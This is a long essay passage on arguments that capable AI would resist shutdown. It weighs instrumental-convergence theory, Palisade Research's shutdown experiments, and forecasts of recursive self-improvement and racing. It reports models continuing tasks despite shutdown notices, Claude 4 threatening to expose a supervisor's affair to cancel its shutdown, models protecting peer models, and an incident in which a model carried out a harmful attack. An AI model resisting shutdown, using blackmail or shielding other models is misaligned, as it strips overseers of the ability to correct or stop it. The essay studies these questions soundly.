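Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but once he objects, it would rather drop it. An AI system could have similar preferences. An urgent shutdown request is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so a system that cares about the danger has a reason to comply. This is a fair objection to treating Thornley's theorem as proof that shutdown will fail. But it applies only to systems that already care about what people want, and Miles worries most about systems that don't.

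A different approach is to remove the system's preference for running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button gave them more time. They rewarded the agents for choosing between short and long runs at random, and for collecting as many coins as they could in either case. Such an agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. But as Thorstad points out, it also doesn't seek extra time when that would be useful, and it presses the button no more often when more coins are available. This loss of performance is a serious drawback by the standard Miles gave Greenberg, which is that a safe design has to perform as well as unsafe ones because otherwise other people will build the unsafe ones.

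### Do most goals favour staying on?

The tea robot is only one example, but the convergence claim covers nearly all goals. In its notes to an October 2022 episode, Towards Data Science credits Alex Turner with leading the first major theoretical study of whether AI systems seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Keeping options open usually means staying on, because an agent that shuts down has none left.

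In a toy example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are ranked from best to worst at random, shutdown comes first a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best choice three quarters of the time. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, shutdown would be best only 1% of the time.

The theorem is about perfectly optimal agents, and real systems are not perfectly optimal. It also counts reward functions without accounting for which ones training tends to produce. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed this second gap in 2023. They assumed that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, but that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. They then considered an unfamiliar situation where the agent could shut down. Any reward function that favours shutdown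 there can be changed by swapping the score for shutdown with the score for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, the new function favours staying on. Each additional state of this kind adds another function that favours staying on, so shutdown becomes less likely as the number of these states grows.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but having so many options doesn't make them less likely to walk away, because they have learned about theft from other cases. Language models also apply lessons to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Thorstad is right that we can infer far more from training than the assumption allows, but not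 always enough to predict what a model will do. In the replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

Thorstad also finds a gap in the informal argument. Staying on may help an agent with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so nobody can predict whether it will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives each. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument must also show that agents would resist shutdown when continuing to run would be catastrophic, but a catastrophe would interfere with many goals.

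This makes the convergence claim conditional. The tea robot fights to keep its owner from switching it off because its utility function contains only tea. A robot that gave enough weight to its owner's wishes would let the owner press the button. Whether a capable system resists correction therefore depends largely on whether its developers left something important out of its goal or gave it too little weight.

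### The shutdown experiments

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test real systems for resistance. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive assessment so far is an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

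They then told the models to allow the shutdown. This cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the models might simply have been unsure which instruction took priority. According to Thorstad, they made the stronger instructions clearer by telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

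Their result doesn't rule out a survival instinct in those models, since the clearer instructions may have outweighed one, but it makes the experiment poor evidence for one. The result counts for less against Miles's argument, because his robot has no survival instinct. It blocks the button to finish making the tea, much as a model might avoid shutdown to finish its maths problems. Unlike the robot, though, the models changed their behaviour when given a clear instruction, which suggests that they were partly trying to follow instructions. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. We also can't learn much from the experiments about a goal that a model has acquired in training, which a sentence in the prompt might not override.

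The result of another 2025 experiment is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. To do this, it had to represent the shutdown as an event in the world and find a way to influence the person responsible, which is the kind of reasoning Miles says AlphaGo can't do.

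Models may also resist correction for a reason that the convergence argument leaves out. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models act to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating a human tendency to protect others, learned from human data, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Instrumental convergence doesn't readily explain this behavior, because another model's survival needn't help a model with its own task. If imitation explains it, a model might resist a shutdown even when it has no unfinished task, and clearer task instructions would do little to prevent that.

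## Why Miles says the work cannot wait

If a capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction, people have to get the goal right before they build it. How long they have depends largely on when AI will be better than people at AI research, the question that opens the episode's notes on Towards Data Science. Harris wrote in those notes that progress in AI had "consistently surprised just about everyone", including the people who build the systems.

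### Recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

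In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the argument as a ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving further

While people do nearly all the design work, the effort put into it grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work, each improvement also increases the effort put into the next one. Progress then speeds up unless the difficulty of making improvements rises at least as fast as the effort.

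As a toy example, suppose that each improvement doubles the speed of research and that the first one takes 12 months.

| Difficulty of each new improvement | Months that successive improvements take |
|---|---|
| Same as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Twice the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times the last | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |
| Same as the last, but with six months of experiments that nobody can speed up | 12, 9, 7.5, 6.75 |

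If each improvement is as hard as the last, any number of them fit into 24 months, which is the intelligence explosion Good described. If the difficulty triples each time, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. If every improvement needs six months of experiments, improvements can come at most twice a year.

The hypothesis assumes that gains in research compound and that nothing external limits them. A very fast AI researcher would still have to wait for a training run to finish. A company without enough computers couldn't test all its ideas, and some questions need data that nobody has collected yet.

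Miles discussed these limits in 2025 with Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. He agreed that the need for people to check research limits its speed. But he expected the checks to become rarer as AI systems learned to work alone for longer, and pointed out that a month is long enough for a whole research project. He also expected companies to own so much computing power by then that a better method could run fast and in many copies, at least in the short term.

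He also argued that machines could become much more intelligent than people. Culture changes much faster than biology, so our ancestors presumably built a technological civilisation about as soon as they were clever enough to. If so, humans are close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. This is a good reason to think much greater intelligence is possible, but we can't tell from it how hard each step would be.

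Self-improvement would also raise the alignment problem again. Miles told Shapira that an AI system would want its successor to share its goals, for the same reason people want AI to share theirs, and that it might fail to achieve this, just as people might. He expected the research to produce methods that work better than today's language models, and much of what people had learned about making language models behave would then no longer be relevant.

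### Few researchers and many competitors

In early 2021 Miles had more immediate reasons for urgency. Hardly anyone was working on alignment when he and Byford spoke. Miles said that a computer vision researcher might be the world expert on one small change to one algorithm, whereas each safety researcher had an enormous area to cover. Some approaches had only two people working on them, one who thought of the idea and one with an interesting criticism of it. He expected these approaches to be fields full of people in five or ten years.

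Miles also worried that if an almost certainly safe AGI needed twice the computing power of an unsafe one, somebody else might well build the unsafe one first. He therefore thought that researchers had to build a safe AGI, which he called solving the problem "on hard mode", before anybody else built an unsafe one. He liked methods in which the system under development helps to build its own successor, because they might make AI safer and more capable at once. These methods rely on the same feedback as recursive self-improvement, so they only help if the early systems are trustworthy enough to do the work.

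Miles thought there was no point in racing to build an unsafe AGI, since the winner would be king of a destroyed world. He would much rather have 1% of a utopia than 100% of an apocalypse. Whether this persuades developers depends on how dangerous they think racing is, so the companies that most underestimate the danger see the most reason to race. Suppose racing raises a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 90% but lowers the chance that its system is safe from 90% to 40%. Its chance of winning with a safe system then falls from 45% to 36%, so it should be careful. But if the company believes its system would still have an 80% chance of being safe, it will estimate its chance of winning safely at 72% and race.

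### The unilateralist's curse

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg pointed out that Miles's reasoning could lead to an arms race if several groups each followed it. Miles had once worried that his videos might do harm, but he decided that if he didn't make them somebody else would, so what mattered was whether he was more careful than that person. He saw AGI in a similar way, because if everyone who cared about safety gave up on it, the people who didn't care would carry on.

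Miles called this the unilateralist's curse. When many people decide separately whether to do something, whoever goes ahead has probably misjudged it most. Greenberg's example was 20 governments that each consider altering the atmosphere to stop global warming. If the idea is bad but not obviously so, and 19 governments reject it but one goes ahead, the result affects the whole world.

If each government has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one does so is

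1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

To bring the total back down to 5%, each of the 20 would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.26%. A mistake can happen even if none of them is reckless or selfish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, suggested that anyone in this position should treat other people's restraint as evidence, so a government that finds itself alone in favour should suspect that it is wrong.

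The figure depends heavily on the governments making their errors independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to go wrong together, and the chance that any of them acted would be closer to 5%. The calculation also leaves out that AI companies watch each other, and that if one goes ahead, the others have more reason to follow.

Miles said that building AGI very slowly, or not at all, was plausibly the best course, but that this option was "not available" because the world was too badly coordinated. He said we had to assume that somebody would try to build it.

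### Etzioni's warning signs

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was Harris's guest on 16 June 2021 in the TDS team's *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI* (2021). The year before, he had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI is very unlikely within the next couple of decades and that people will get clear warning before it comes. He proposed several warning signs, which he called canaries after the birds miners once took underground to detect poisonous gas. They included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Once one of these appeared, he argued, people would still have ample time to design reliable off switches and agree on what AI must never do.

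Etzioni also wanted the argument to rest on evidence. In 2016 he surveyed fellows of a leading AI society, and over 90% of those who answered thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) defended the concern, and Etzioni replied that scientists should assess statements about the risk using data. But his survey was about timing, and a danger 25 years away can still be real.

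The best reason to wait is that early work may be wasted, because someone who tries to make AGI safe without knowing how anyone will build it could easily solve the wrong problem. Miles himself expects new methods to make much of today's alignment work irrelevant. But if those methods come from automated research, people will have very little time to start again.

Etzioni's plan depends on having enough time between the warning and the danger. One of his warning signs, or "canaries", has arguably appeared already, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Researchers have tried for over ten years to design a reliable off switch, but their designs still have serious drawbacks, so "ample time" looks optimistic.

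Miles also doubts that accidents will give people a useful warning. He told Shapira that when AI systems did something malicious in 2025, people found it cute. To frighten people, a system would have to be good at planning and at predicting how they would respond, and by then it might already be too capable to stop. He compared the people waiting for proof to a police chief in *The Simpsons* who wants to see a knife in the victim's back, but not too deep.

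### Is AI research already speeding up?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a stronger case against Miles than Etzioni does, because they don't expect AI progress to be slow. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

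Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so faster discovery won't by itself produce cures much sooner. They complain that many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They would rather make society more resilient, and regard alignment as only one part of managing the risk.

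They are probably right about most of AI's benefits, but harm doesn't always have to pass through the same bottlenecks. A computer attack doesn't need a regulator's approval the way a new drug does. None of the outsiders Claude Mythos 5 affected in the AISI incident had chosen to use it.

Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can take over AI research. Most tests of this use tasks with results anyone can easily check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

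On the same day, 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced that it expected the opposite. The group was known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI research accelerates sharply. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimate was somewhat later. Their new milestone was a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the stage at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of it happening before 2029.

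Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would fit a year's work into seven months. That put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall factor from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, and AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI's factor would be only about 1.2.

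The group's earlier forecasts also relied heavily on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the date by which Kokotajlo sees even odds of fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been using METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Kokotajlo had thought that automated coding would require AI to complete three-year tasks most of the time, but he lowered this to one year because a new Claude model impressed him so much.

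By August, the group preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assume that the extra speed keeps doubling. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has an extra 0.5, which would double to 1 and then 2, making the programmer 2 times and then 3 times as fast. Their dates had hardly changed by then, but they changed a great deal three months later, largely because of a single estimate about one company.

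METR's estimate is consistent with the rejected papers, because AI can speed up a laboratory considerably and still be unable to write a good paper. As long as people have to choose the questions and judge the results, their speed limits how fast research can go. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend on AI learning to do open-ended research very soon, and METR's estimate is only indirect evidence that it will.

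### Miles's expectations and what has happened since

Miles was right to expect a race. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Alignment has also attracted many more people, as Miles predicted. A government institute, several companies and nonprofits such as METR now test models for the kinds of failure he described.

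His worry that safe systems would lose to unsafe ones has not come true so far, at least for everyday misbehaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent it. Companies would have much less reason to pay for safety that customers can't see, and Miles was mainly worried about systems more capable than these.

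It is harder to say whether Miles was right that a careful slowdown was out of reach. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

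The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. In the toy example, a three-month wait before each improvement would limit improvements to four a year, however fast the researchers became. The rule would not stop a company or country that ignored it, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes.

Miles had not expected rival companies to call for a slowdown together. But their call may not lead to one, and Sinha notes that safety fears have dominated public discussion of AI about once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. One of the triggers Sinha names for the latest round is a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. So accidents short of catastrophe can get people's attention, which Miles had doubted in 2025, but they have not yet led to binding international rules.

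Miles had become less fatalistic about coordination by then. He told Shapira that he would support an international treaty against developing more advanced AGI, if it had proper enforcement and a clear test for when work could resume. He would not restrict most other AI, including image and song generators. He added that many people say such a treaty is impossible, and that if everyone believes this, it will be.

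In 2021, Miles thought there was a fairly high chance that a single AI system would get so far ahead that the others hardly mattered. We don't yet know whether he was right. Several companies now have models of similar strength, but he was talking about AGI, and rapid self-improvement could still give one of them a decisive lead.

No one can yet judge his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, either. In 2025 he called any figure below 10% or above 90% overconfident. He said his technical views were fairly stable, but his expectations of how people would respond varied with his blood sugar and how well he had slept. He was fairly confident that humanity would be fine if it made all the right choices, and equally confident that ignoring the problem would end in disaster.

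A range this wide is of little use for predicting what will happen, but Miles didn't think a more exact figure would change what people should do. If engineers disagreed about whether a skyscraper had an 80% or a 3% chance of collapsing, he said, nobody should build it until they had a sound technical argument that it would stand.
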